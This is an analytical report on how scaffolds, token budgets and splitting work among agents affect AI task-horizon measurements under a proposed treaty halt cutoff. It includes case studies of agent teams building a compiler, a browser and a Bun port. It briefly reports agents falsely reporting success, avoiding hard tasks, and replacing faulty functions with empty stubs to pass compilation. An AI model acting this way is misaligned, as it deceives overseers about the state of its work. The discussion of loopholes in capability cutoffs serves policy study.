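GPT-5's slope was about 0.57, meaning the natural logarithm of its odds of success fell by that much each time task length doubled. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeded 50% of the time, was 2 hours 17 minutes. Suppose a better scaffold raises its success rate on tasks of that length to 64%. The odds rise from 1 to 0.64/0.36, or 1.78, and their logarithm rises from 0 to about 0.57. Dividing that increase by the slope gives one doubling, so the horizon becomes about 4 hours 34 minutes.

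| Success at the old horizon, in the better scaffold | Horizon multiplied by | Equivalent progress at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.3 | 1.3 months |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2.6 months |
| 64% | 2.0 | 3.6 months |
| 70% | 2.8 | 5.3 months |
| 80% | 5.4 | 8.8 months |

Modest gains in success lengthen the horizon a lot because the curve is shallow. With a steeper slope of 1, the same rise to 64% would lengthen the horizon by only about half. If a scaffold mainly helps with long tasks, for example by keeping better notes, it also changes the slope, so inspectors would have to measure success at several task lengths.

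The conversion suggests the two findings on Opus 4.5 may conflict less than they seem to. If SWE-bench Pro's tasks were all about the same length and GPT-5's slope applied to them, the rise from 45.9% to 55.4% would make the horizon about 1.6 times as long. METR's test could have missed a gain of that size if its standard error was as large as in the earlier illustration.

ARC-AGI-3 scores cannot be converted this way, because they are not success rates. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%, since many took more actions than the benchmark's human baseline. A model can likewise finish a game and score badly. The conversion also needs a slope relating success to human working time, which the benchmark does not provide.

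Putting the scores into the formula anyway gives absurd results. With GPT-5's slope, going from 62.7% to 99.9% would multiply the horizon by about 2,400. If Astra had scored 98.4% in the adapter, as it did at medium effort, the factor would be 80. The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that a harness can hide a model's ability, but they don't show by how many hours it shortens the measured horizon.

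### Token budgets

A clause that names a scaffold also has to set a budget, which in some fields has a larger effect than any of the software changes above. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. It usually reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, so its horizons aren't directly comparable with METR's 50% horizons.

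In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that horizons became "impossible to calculate", since a model that succeeds at every task length has no point where its success curve crosses 80%. Even with the cap, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks estimated to take more than eight hours.

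According to AISI's July comparison, *More compute, more capability*, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the frontier's 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At METR's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a sevenfold gain equals about ten months of progress. The sevenfold figure is uncertain because the longest task AISI listed in May took 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably goes beyond what AISI could test directly.

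The token budget also affected the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A government that used the smaller budget would expect models to reach the cutoff later than one that tested the same models with the larger budget.

Software tasks look different. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a broader study by researchers at the institute, tested models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment gave six models one ReAct-style scaffold and very large budgets, and compared these budgets with the largest that testers typically use for each benchmark.

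| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

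The small gains on software fit METR's finding that quadrupling Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code barely changed its horizon. Software agents do benefit from more tokens. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when budgets rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But testers of software agents were already using budgets above the range where most of the improvement occurs.

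McFadyen and colleagues found a larger effect from letting agents submit more than one answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, the success rate rose 14 points from the first submission to the best one. Even agents that never learned whether an answer was correct gained nearly 13 points. On GPT-5's curve, a 14-point gain corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so a treaty's rules on resubmission could matter as much as its choice of scaffold.

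A token budget that is ample today may be too small for a cutoff of many hours. AISI found that the tokens a task needs grow with the time it takes a person, roughly in proportion or a little more slowly. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If that relation held, a similar 40-hour task would need about 50 to 60 million. The clause considered earlier, with a 40-hour cutoff and a budget of 16 million tokens, could then hardly ever trigger a halt on such work.

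Inspectors could afford to raise the cap, at least for cyber tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, 1,000 runs would cost about $10,000. The institute also found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points, so inspectors could test several budgets and check whether success was still rising at the largest.

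### What could reconcile the results

Some studies found large effects and others found none, possibly because they differed in what the agent retains, the kind of task, and the model's generation and training.

Memory is the explanation for scaffold gains with the clearest experimental support. OpenAI and ARC Prize each kept the model and the games the same and changed mainly how the harness handled past reasoning and long histories. Neither published separate scores for those two features, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the gain. Memory may also explain the tie in METR's test, if ReAct, Triframe and the commercial products all let agents keep what they need, but METR did not test this. Running ReAct twice on METR's tasks, once with the model's reasoning retained and once without, would check this directly.

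Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Model* that compressing an agent's context could hurt its performance when it had to write a whole program. Their models ran with thinking switched off and had no private reasoning to preserve, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. But it gives inspectors a reason to test compaction before making it compulsory.

The same study is the best test of whether the kind of task matters. Hu and colleagues ran ten Chinese open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a full coding product, on three kinds of software work. When the task was to repair a known fault, OpenCode's advantage shrank as models improved. On open-ended work across a whole codebase, the stronger models benefited from OpenCode, because only they could make good use of its more complicated workflow. Long tasks are more likely to resemble open-ended work, so a tie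 between the two scaffolds on short repairs would be poor evidence about a 40-hour cutoff.

Research work may be an exception. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tests the stages of a research project, and its best result was 68.3%, for Opus 4.7 in mini-SWE-agent. The stronger model added 11.5 points in mini-SWE-agent but only 6.1 in Claude Code, perhaps because a rigid workflow limits a capable model. A halt agreement concerned with automated AI research would need comparisons on research tasks.

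The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds matter less for more capable models, as Starace predicted before running the experiment. On the easier questions, the gap between scaffolds for Anthropic's models shrank from 25 points for the weakest to 3 for the strongest, once Starace excluded the spoiled runs. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest for the strongest model. Very small gaps on easy tasks may only mean that the model gets most of them right in any scaffold.

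McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could do more with a long run but generally gained less from splitting the same budget across ten separate attempts. Better models may therefore need longer runs and less help with retries. Weak models can also depend heavily on their harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six open-source harnesses in which one lightweight model's success rate varied by up to 44 points.

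Training for a particular scaffold is the least tested explanation. OpenAI says it trains its models to keep private reasoning in the conversation, which would explain why they do badly when a harness removes it. But in METR's test, models did not clearly do better in their developer's own product, so training for a product may matter less than training to rely on a few features that many scaffolds share.

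Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tried to make a small model, Qwen3-8B, less dependent on its harness by giving it extra training on attempts from four harnesses. Its average success rate rose by less than one percentage point, and it did not clearly improve in a fifth harness left out of the training. The choice of harness had a much larger effect, with average success rates ranging from 2.1% to 9.3%. Because these rates are so low, the experiment is weak evidence about frontier models, but it does not support the hope that training on several harnesses will make the choice of harness unimportant.

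A direct test would train two copies of a frontier model, one in its developer's scaffold and the other in several different scaffolds, and compare both copies under both conditions. Only a developer could afford that. Inspectors can run a cheaper version by adding the developer's memory settings to the reference scaffold one at a time and measuring the horizon after each change, as long as the developer tells them which settings the model saw in training.

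## When a long task can be split among short-horizon agents

Testing agents one at a time leaves a loophole only if agents below the cutoff can split up work that is too long for any one of them. Some long jobs are so easy to split that METR doesn't count them as long tasks. Others take effort to split, and a team's chance of finishing them depends heavily on whether it can check each piece before building on it.

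### What counts as one task

Under METR's rule, work that anyone could trivially split, such as a thousand one-hour math problems, does not count as one long task. METR treats searching a ten-million-word text the same way, because many people could each search a part. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR shares another example from her colleague Tom Cunningham. One person might need ten hours to count the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina*, but 300 people could do it in about a minute.

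Without this rule, testers could get almost any horizon they liked. On a curve with a 27-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope of 0.565, an agent solves a one-hour problem 94% of the time, so it would solve about 936 out of a thousand such problems. Testers who scored the set as one 1,000-hour task could make the agent fail almost every time by requiring all the answers to be correct, or give it a 1,000-hour horizon by requiring only 900.

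The drawback of the rule is that a horizon doesn't measure how much work agents do in total. A laboratory could use agents with a horizon of a few hours to try ten thousand small variations on a training method, and only a limit on quantity, such as a compute cap, would stop it.

The word "trivially" is also open to dispute. The hypothetical accounting rewrite counts as one 100-hour task because its parts depend on one another. If someone found a way to divide it into twenty independent parts, it would become a five-hour task done twenty times, and success would no longer be evidence of a long horizon. A treaty would have to specify who classifies the tasks, and the parties should settle this before any model attempts them.

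### Why longer work may divide more easily

Cotra argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. People can hardly share a one-hour task such as debugging one failing test, because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has separate parts, but they keep affecting each other, so whoever writes the game's rules soon needs to know how the graphics work. For a month-long job, several people can work from a design document that sets out how the pieces fit together, and teams nearly always divide jobs that take years.

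On Cotra's view, a software project of many months may be a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some would plan and assign the work, others would carry it out, and written records would replace any one agent's memory of the project. A single-agent cutoff above 80 hours would then take effect too late, because agents could already do longer work by sharing it. Cotra allows for exceptions, such as a mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture.

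Cotra also doubts that division will fully work. People on large projects benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that task lists don't capture. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough that workers without that sense could complete the parts might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and can keep at tedious work, so they could do far more planning and documentation than human teams do.

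This argument rests on experience with human projects, and METR's task suite can't test it. METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human tasks require collaboration.

Cunningham has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large human team would need, instead of the time one person would need. The horse count would be a one-minute task by this measure. According to Cotra, the two times have been very similar for METR's tasks so far, which run up to about 20 hours, but they could now diverge quickly. If a large team could finish almost any software project in 100 hours, an agent whose horizon reached 100 hours of team time would have an almost unlimited horizon in one person's hours.

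The time a team of people needs to finish a task reflects only the work that can't be sped up by adding workers, so this measure would suit a government worried about an agent that follows one long plan. The time one person needs is closer to the amount of labor AI can replace, which matters more to a government worried about automated research. Team time would also be more expensive to measure because testers would have to hire whole teams, and they would have to decide how large and experienced those teams should be.

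### A 160-hour job in forty pieces

Suppose a job would take one skilled person 160 hours, about a month of work. The agents have a horizon of 27 hours, the highest that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models, and their log-odds of success fall by 0.565 with each doubling of task length, as GPT-5's do. The job is 2.57 doublings longer than the horizon, so one agent working alone has odds of success of exp(−0.565 × 2.57), or about 0.23 to 1, which is a 19% chance.

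Suppose the job is split into forty 4-hour pieces, all of which must succeed. An agent completes a 4-hour piece 82.6% of the time. If the pieces are independent and each gets one try, the chance that all forty succeed is 0.826⁴⁰, or about 0.05%. This is about 400 times lower than the chance of success without splitting the job.

A checker changes this completely. Suppose it always recognizes good and bad work, and the team may try each piece up to three times. A piece now fails only if all three tries fail, which happens 0.5% of the time (0.174³), and all forty pieces succeed 81% of the time. In general, with n pieces, up to r tries at each and a failure rate of f per try, the chance of success is:

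P = (1 − fʳ)ⁿ

| How the team divides the job | One try at each piece | Up to three tries, perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 piece of 160 hours | 19% | 47% |
| 4 pieces of 40 hours | 3% | 42% |
| 10 pieces of 16 hours | 0.7% | 53% |
| 20 pieces of 8 hours | 0.2% | 67% |
| 40 pieces of 4 hours | 0.05% | 81% |
| 160 pieces of 1 hour | 0.003% | 96% |

Part of the improvement from 19% to 81% comes from retrying, since one agent with three checked tries at the whole job would succeed 47% of the time. It would need eight tries to reach 81%. Splitting helps because the team catches mistakes early and repeats only four hours of work instead of 160. With up to three tries per piece, the team makes 48 attempts on average, equivalent to 193 hours of human work. A single agent with up to three tries at the whole job would average 395 hours.

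A single agent could also do all of this by stopping after each piece, running the same check and starting the next piece with a fresh context. The mathematical model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) treats such an agent as equivalent to a chain of separate ones. A test of scaffolded systems could therefore capture much of the gain from dividing a task, if the scaffold divided and checked the work.

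The result doesn't depend much on the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies slopes between 0.54 and 0.69. Across that range, a single agent succeeds 14 to 20% of the time, and the team with a perfect checker succeeds 77 to 92% of the time.

### If failure builds up at a constant rate

The 0.05% looks odd beside the 19% because an agent working alone has to do all the same pieces. The calculation treats each piece as an unrelated 4-hour task of average difficulty. In a real project, the pieces probably share some of the same difficulties, so they tend to succeed or fail together. An agent working alone can also go back and fix an early mistake.

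*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simpler model that removes the discrepancy. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. The agent therefore has a half-life, the task length at which its chance of success falls to half, which is its 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. Dividing the work doesn't change the chance of success, so an agent is as likely to complete one 60-minute task as it is to complete all six of the 10-minute tasks that make it up.

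In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data. A curve with a declining failure rate fitted better for every model. Its shape parameter, k, was about 0.6, where 1 would mean a constant rate. The table applies all three curves, each with a 27-hour horizon, to the 160-hour job.

| Curve | One agent, whole job | Forty pieces, one try each | Forty pieces, up to three tries, perfect checker |
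|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 19% | 0.05% | 81% |
| Constant failure rate | 1.6% | 1.6% | 96% |
| Declining failure rate (k = 0.6) | 13% | 0.01% | 73% |

The curves' estimates differ most for the single agent, because 160 hours is far beyond the horizon. Under each curve, a team with a perfect checker would usually finish.

Ord's revised reading goes further than the data allow. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a horizon curve can't show that failure rates decline during a task. If an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as GPT-5's was, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve even if the failure rate within each task were constant or rising.

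Either explanation is a problem for a team. If an agent's failure rate really does fall as it works, every fresh agent starts again at the riskiest stage. If tasks simply differ in difficulty, a fresh start adds no risk, but an agent that fails a hard piece will probably fail it again.

### Pieces that always fail

The 81% figure is calculated as if each failure were bad luck and another try had the same chance of success as the first. METR's results contradict this, since GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Zhao cites a wider analysis of METR's data, in which agents either succeeded on every run or failed on every run in 83% of cases. If runs were independent, that would happen in about 60% of cases.

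Suppose 2% of all pieces are ones the agents can never do. The chance that a 40-piece job contains none of them is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%, and retries cannot raise the success rate above that. The maximum is 67% if the agents can never do 1% of pieces, and 13% if they can never do 5%.

The true share of impossible pieces could be higher than any of these. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 failed about half of its attempts, and about two-thirds of those failures were on the third of tasks that it always failed. Agents in the example fail 17% of the time on 4-hour pieces. If about two-thirds of those failures were also on impossible pieces, about 12% of pieces would be impossible, and the team would finish less than 1% of jobs.

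That estimate is probably too pessimistic. An agent with a 10% chance at a task will fail six runs in a row more than half the time, so some of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed were probably very hard for it rather than impossible. Also, 4-hour pieces are far shorter than a 27-hour horizon, and more of the failures on such short tasks may be slips. Testers could check this by running agents dozens of times on short tasks, which is much cheaper than testing whole teams on month-long ones.

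Instead of retrying a piece that keeps failing, a team can divide it further, give it to a different model or ask a person. If 2% of pieces are impossible for the agents, a 160-hour job contains about three hours of such work on average, and at 12% it contains about 19 hours. A company could pay an engineer to do that much. According to METR's note, however, agents will probably fail in more complex ways as they need help less often, so each intervention may take longer.

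### Checkers that pass bad work

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that a perfect checker with unlimited independent retries eliminates errors. Real checkers sometimes reject good work, which mostly wastes attempts but can cause part of the task to fail if the number of tries is small. They also sometimes pass bad work, which is worse because other agents then build on it.

The next table returns to the forty pieces with up to three tries each, and assumes that the checker never rejects good work.

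| Share of bad work the checker catches | Chance that all forty pieces are right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 81% |
| 99% | 75% |
| 95% | 55% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 2% |

Extra tries help little once most of the remaining errors come from the checker accepting bad work. A checker that catches 90% of bad work will still accept a wrong version of about 2% of pieces, however many tries the agents get, which limits the success rate on the whole task to 43%.

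The accuracy of AI models that judge other agents' work varies greatly by field. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested five such models. On software repairs, they found 32% to 82% of the cases they were meant to find, and more than a third of their flags were wrong. On command-line tasks, they found 92% to 98%. A small model trained for checking was better than two frontier models at choosing the best of several attempts, so results from general-purpose judges may understate what a well-equipped team could do.

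A checker built on the same model as the worker may also share the worker's blind spots. Anchan and Sen account for this by multiplying the checker's catch rate by the chance that it does not share the cause of the failure. If a checker catches 95% of bad work but shares the cause 10% of the time, its effective catch rate is 85.5%, and the team's chance of success falls from 55% to 26%.

Teams without a checker can have several copies do each piece and take a majority vote. This works best when the answers are short enough to compare, which is rarely true of programs or research reports. If nine copies made independent errors, their majority vote would be right on forty pieces in a row 65% of the time. But if the copies all succeeded or failed together on 12% of pieces, a figure Anchan and Sen use as an illustration, every copy would be wrong on about 2% of pieces. Even an unlimited number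 of copies could not then raise the chance of getting all forty pieces right above 43%.

The kind of work therefore matters as much as its length. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) calls a task "stepwise decomposable" if it divides into steps whose results someone can accept or reject. Much software qualifies, because programmers can write a test for each part. Choosing a new research direction may not, because success in such work can be ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. A team of agents could be far above a cutoff on software tasks but gain little from dividing research tasks that take people the same number of hours.

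### Splits that lose information

The calculation so far assumes that the forty pieces fit together perfectly. In practice, an agent that takes over from another gets a summary that may leave out something important. Suppose each handoff has a 1% chance of losing something that ruins the job. Forty pieces in a row need 39 handoffs, which reduce the chance of success from 81% to 55%. Twenty 8-hour pieces then have the same chance of success. With 160 one-hour pieces, the chance falls from 96% to 19%, no better than one agent making a single attempt.

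Tasks that split cleanly may be even rarer outside software. Epoch AI says one of the main reasons AI has not automated many jobs that take people an hour or even ten minutes is that tasks come bundled together.

Splitting a task can still help despite the losses at each handoff, because agents make more mistakes as their context fills up. In Anchan and Sen's model, dividing the work helps only if an agent's accuracy depends on how much it has already read. If accuracy falls with each step, dividing the work does better once a job is long enough, and the best length for each piece grows with the square root of the loss per handoff. They tested the model on reconciling a financial ledger. Using measurements of how fast accuracy fell and how much was lost in a handoff, they predicted that five-step agents would overtake a single agent at about 10 steps. The divided system did better than the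 single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time.

Zhao found a similar effect with chains of simple arithmetic. One model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. In a further experiment, when the model was given the second half as a new task, starting from the correct midpoint, its errors fell back to the level of the short task. Most of the drop in accuracy on the longer task came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. A second model also did worse on the longer task, but the lists explained only about half of its drop. The size of the effect may be different for agents writing software, since these were small open models doing sums.

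The results of both experiments support giving each worker only the information it needs. But this also deprives workers of the sense of the whole that Cotra thinks large projects depend on. A ledger entry or a line of arithmetic requires little of that sense, so both experiments are weak tests of Cotra's doubt.

### The labor of splitting

Someone also has to plan the pieces. In Cotra's example, planning takes a third as long as the project. For a 160-hour job that would be 53 hours, about twice the agents' horizon, so an agent would produce a good plan only 36% of the time. Even with a perfect checker for the forty pieces, the whole job would succeed 30% of the time. That is better than a single attempt by one agent, but worse than the 47% success rate of three checked attempts at the whole job. Splitting the job would beat 47% only if the planning took a person less than about 18 hours.

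Teams can draft several plans, but plans are hard to check because their faults may appear only when the finished pieces don't fit together. If a checker could reliably recognize a bad plan before work began, three tries at planning would raise the overall chance of success from 30% to 60%.

Sometimes the customer has already done much of this work by specifying the job in detail. Cotra guessed in March 2026 that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on some extremely well-specified software tasks, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. If that guess was right, a single-agent cutoff of 40 hours would have come too late for those jobs, though agents were still far from reaching it on loosely specified work.

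## What agent teams have completed and where they have failed

Agents with task horizons of hours have already finished software jobs that would take people months. How strongly these jobs demonstrate the loophole depends on whether people had fully specified the goal, whether software could check the parts of the work, and how much longer the whole job was than the agents' measured horizon.

### A million moves without an error

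The most extreme division of work so far is in a puzzle, Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone and without tools go wrong after a few hundred moves at most. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), agents using a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, completed every move without a mistake.

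Their system makes a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system collects answers until one leads every other by three votes. It discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because these are more often wrong. If each answer is right with probability p, the winner needs a lead of k votes, and the puzzle takes s moves, the chance of a perfect solution is at least:

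P = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting. If the winning answer must lead by three votes, the chance is 99.9%. At an error rate of 1%, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance, but a lead of four gives 99%. These figures assume that errors are independent, which was nearly true here, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

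This success is little evidence about how agent teams perform on long tasks. The puzzle is a short task on METR's scale, because a skilled person with a computer would write a short program and finish in minutes. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and the division into moves, and they leave open-ended "insights" to future work. Their method needs tiny steps because votes count only when answers match exactly, and two agents will hardly ever write the same 500 lines of code, though they will often choose the same next move.

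### A C compiler from sixteen agents

Splitting work among agents has also succeeded on a much less mechanical job. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how 16 agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks. It builds a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The project used about 2.1 billion tokens over nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000.

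No agent managed the others. Whenever an agent's session ended, a simple loop started a new session with an empty context, and the new session read the notes that earlier ones had left. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file in a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the other agents' and deleted the file.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the agents' working environment. He found test suites, wrote scripts to check the compiler on real programs, and watched for mistakes that the tests missed. When agents began breaking old features while adding new ones, he added automatic checks to block those changes.

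The agents could no longer divide the work when they reached the Linux kernel. Until then, each could work on a different failing test or small program. But the kernel was "one giant task", so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel while the new compiler handled a random selection of files. If the kernel then failed, the fault was probably in those files, so different agents could work on different bugs. A person found this way to split the hardest part of the job, and it required a correct compiler to compare against.

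The compiler calls GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiles run less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimizations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults, but new features and repairs often broke features that already worked. Simon Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* summarizes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM and compared the result to a "competent textbook implementation".

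Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra estimates that a person would need many weeks or months to build such a compiler. Even one month of work is about 14 times the horizon. This is the clearest case of agents finishing a job far beyond what they can do in one attempt. But Carlini did not report running a single agent in the same loop, so one agent working through many fresh sessions in sequence might also have finished the job. The model also mattered, since Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler but not one that compiled large real programs.

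### A browser from two thousand agents

Cursor, which makes coding software, tried a larger team on a less clearly defined job. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin of Cursor reports that hundreds of agents spent nearly a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor's experiments as a whole used trillions of tokens.

Lin had started with one agent. With Opus 4.5, it lost track of the work and kept reporting success. With newer OpenAI models, the agent could build a simple browser that did not run JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. According to Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, a complete browser engine would have been "prohibitively slow" with one agent. Cursor therefore added agents mainly to speed up the work.

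The first teams worked badly. Agents with equal roles coordinated through a shared file that each had to lock before editing. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of one to three. The agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin then tried several hierarchies. In the final one, a planner divides the project among subplanners, which can divide their parts again. Each worker completes one task and reports back without communicating with other workers.

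In Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin says that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. In a demonstration, the browser displayed pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly. JavaScript did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing that part. The agents also used outside libraries for work that Lin thought they should perhaps have done themselves, including much of the page layout.

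Nobody could steer a run once it had started, but the researchers rewrote the instructions and redesigned the team between runs. One early version's architecture could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the initial specification. The agents had copies of the official web standards, but those don't specify which features to build first or which libraries to allow. To check their work, the agents had the Rust compiler, which rejects many kinds of faulty code, and reference images of correctly drawn pages.

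A much smaller project casts doubt on how much the team was needed. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a programmer who directed a single Codex agent for three days. The agent wrote 20,000 lines of code, about one-eightieth of the 1.6 million that Willison attributes to Cursor's project, and used no outside Rust libraries. The resulting browser displayed Willison's own site almost perfectly. The comparison is uneven, because this browser may support far fewer features than Cursor's and the programmer steered the agent throughout. But it shows that using a large team and writing a million lines of code is poor evidence that a job required them.

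### One engineer and the Bun port

The largest of these jobs is also the hardest to credit to agents alone. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 agents worked at once and that the port cost around $165,000. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

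Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At METR's figure of 167 working hours a month, that is about 6,000 hours, or more than 200 times the 27-hour horizon the best public models had reached by November. The ratio overstates the achievement, because much of the work could be split by file. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, so 6,000 hours comes to about four hours per file. The files interacted mainly after the first draft, when agents had to untangle circular dependencies and fix about 16,000 compiler errors.

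The old program specified the new one almost completely, and Bun's existing tests made more than a million separate checks. Sumner also spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files. Two minutes into the full run, agents began undoing each other's work, so Sumner had the rules changed. Later, when he asked agents to make the code compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty ones. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

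For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and had Claude correct the process that produced it. If he worked ten hours a day, he contributed 110 hours, less than 2% of the time he estimated the job would take by hand. But those hours included the planning and supervision that kept dozens of agents from doing useless work. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the project as "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". To separate the agents' contribution from Sumner's, someone would have to repeat the port with the same tests and either no engineer or an engineer with one agent.

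The tests also missed 19 known regressions, features that worked before the port but broke after it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner's team has since fixed all 19.

| Project | Had people specified the goal? | Could software check the pieces? | Agents' horizon and length of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million-move puzzle | Fully, including the strategy | Yes, though the system relied on votes | Horizon not measured; minutes for a programmer |
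| C compiler | Mostly, since it had to match GCC | Yes, with tests that Carlini assembled | About 12 hours; weeks or months |
| Cursor's browser | In part, through web standards | In part | About 5 hours for the best model measured by the start of 2026; months |
| Bun port | Almost fully, by the old program | Yes, with existing tests | At most 27 hours; about 6,000 hours |

The job lengths for the three software projects are estimates, since nobody timed people doing the work. The main accounts come from employees of companies that sell coding agents and don't show how often such projects fail.

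### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

Controlled comparisons can show what a team adds, as long as the single agent gets the same budget.

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested this on tasks that ask for a whole program or library. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks and ran them in Codex, first with one agent and then with permission to start subagents. The score is the share of hidden tests that the finished program passes. On one of the benchmarks, ProgramBench, agents can run a working copy of the program they have to rebuild. The table gives the ProgramBench results for three generations of OpenAI's Sol models.

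| Model | One agent | With subagents | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

These gains are small. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from a single task. At equal cost, one agent matched or beat the team on both benchmarks.

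Subagents helped more on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, but the average gain shrank from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues found that single agents often stopped as soon as their own narrow checks passed. Adding a one-sentence instruction to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 6.7 points. The instruction increased the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for subagents. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked longer before stopping, so neither the instruction nor the subagents improved its score much.

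The longest runs were less favorable to single agents. On three hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues made both setups continue for hours after they would have stopped. At equal cost, the team finished clearly ahead on one task, slightly ahead on another and behind on the third. Part of the team's advantage came from fresh context. When the researchers cleared a single agent's memory every three hours, the agent improved its existing program about as much per dollar as a new team that started from the same code. A scaffold could clear the memory automatically without adding a second agent.

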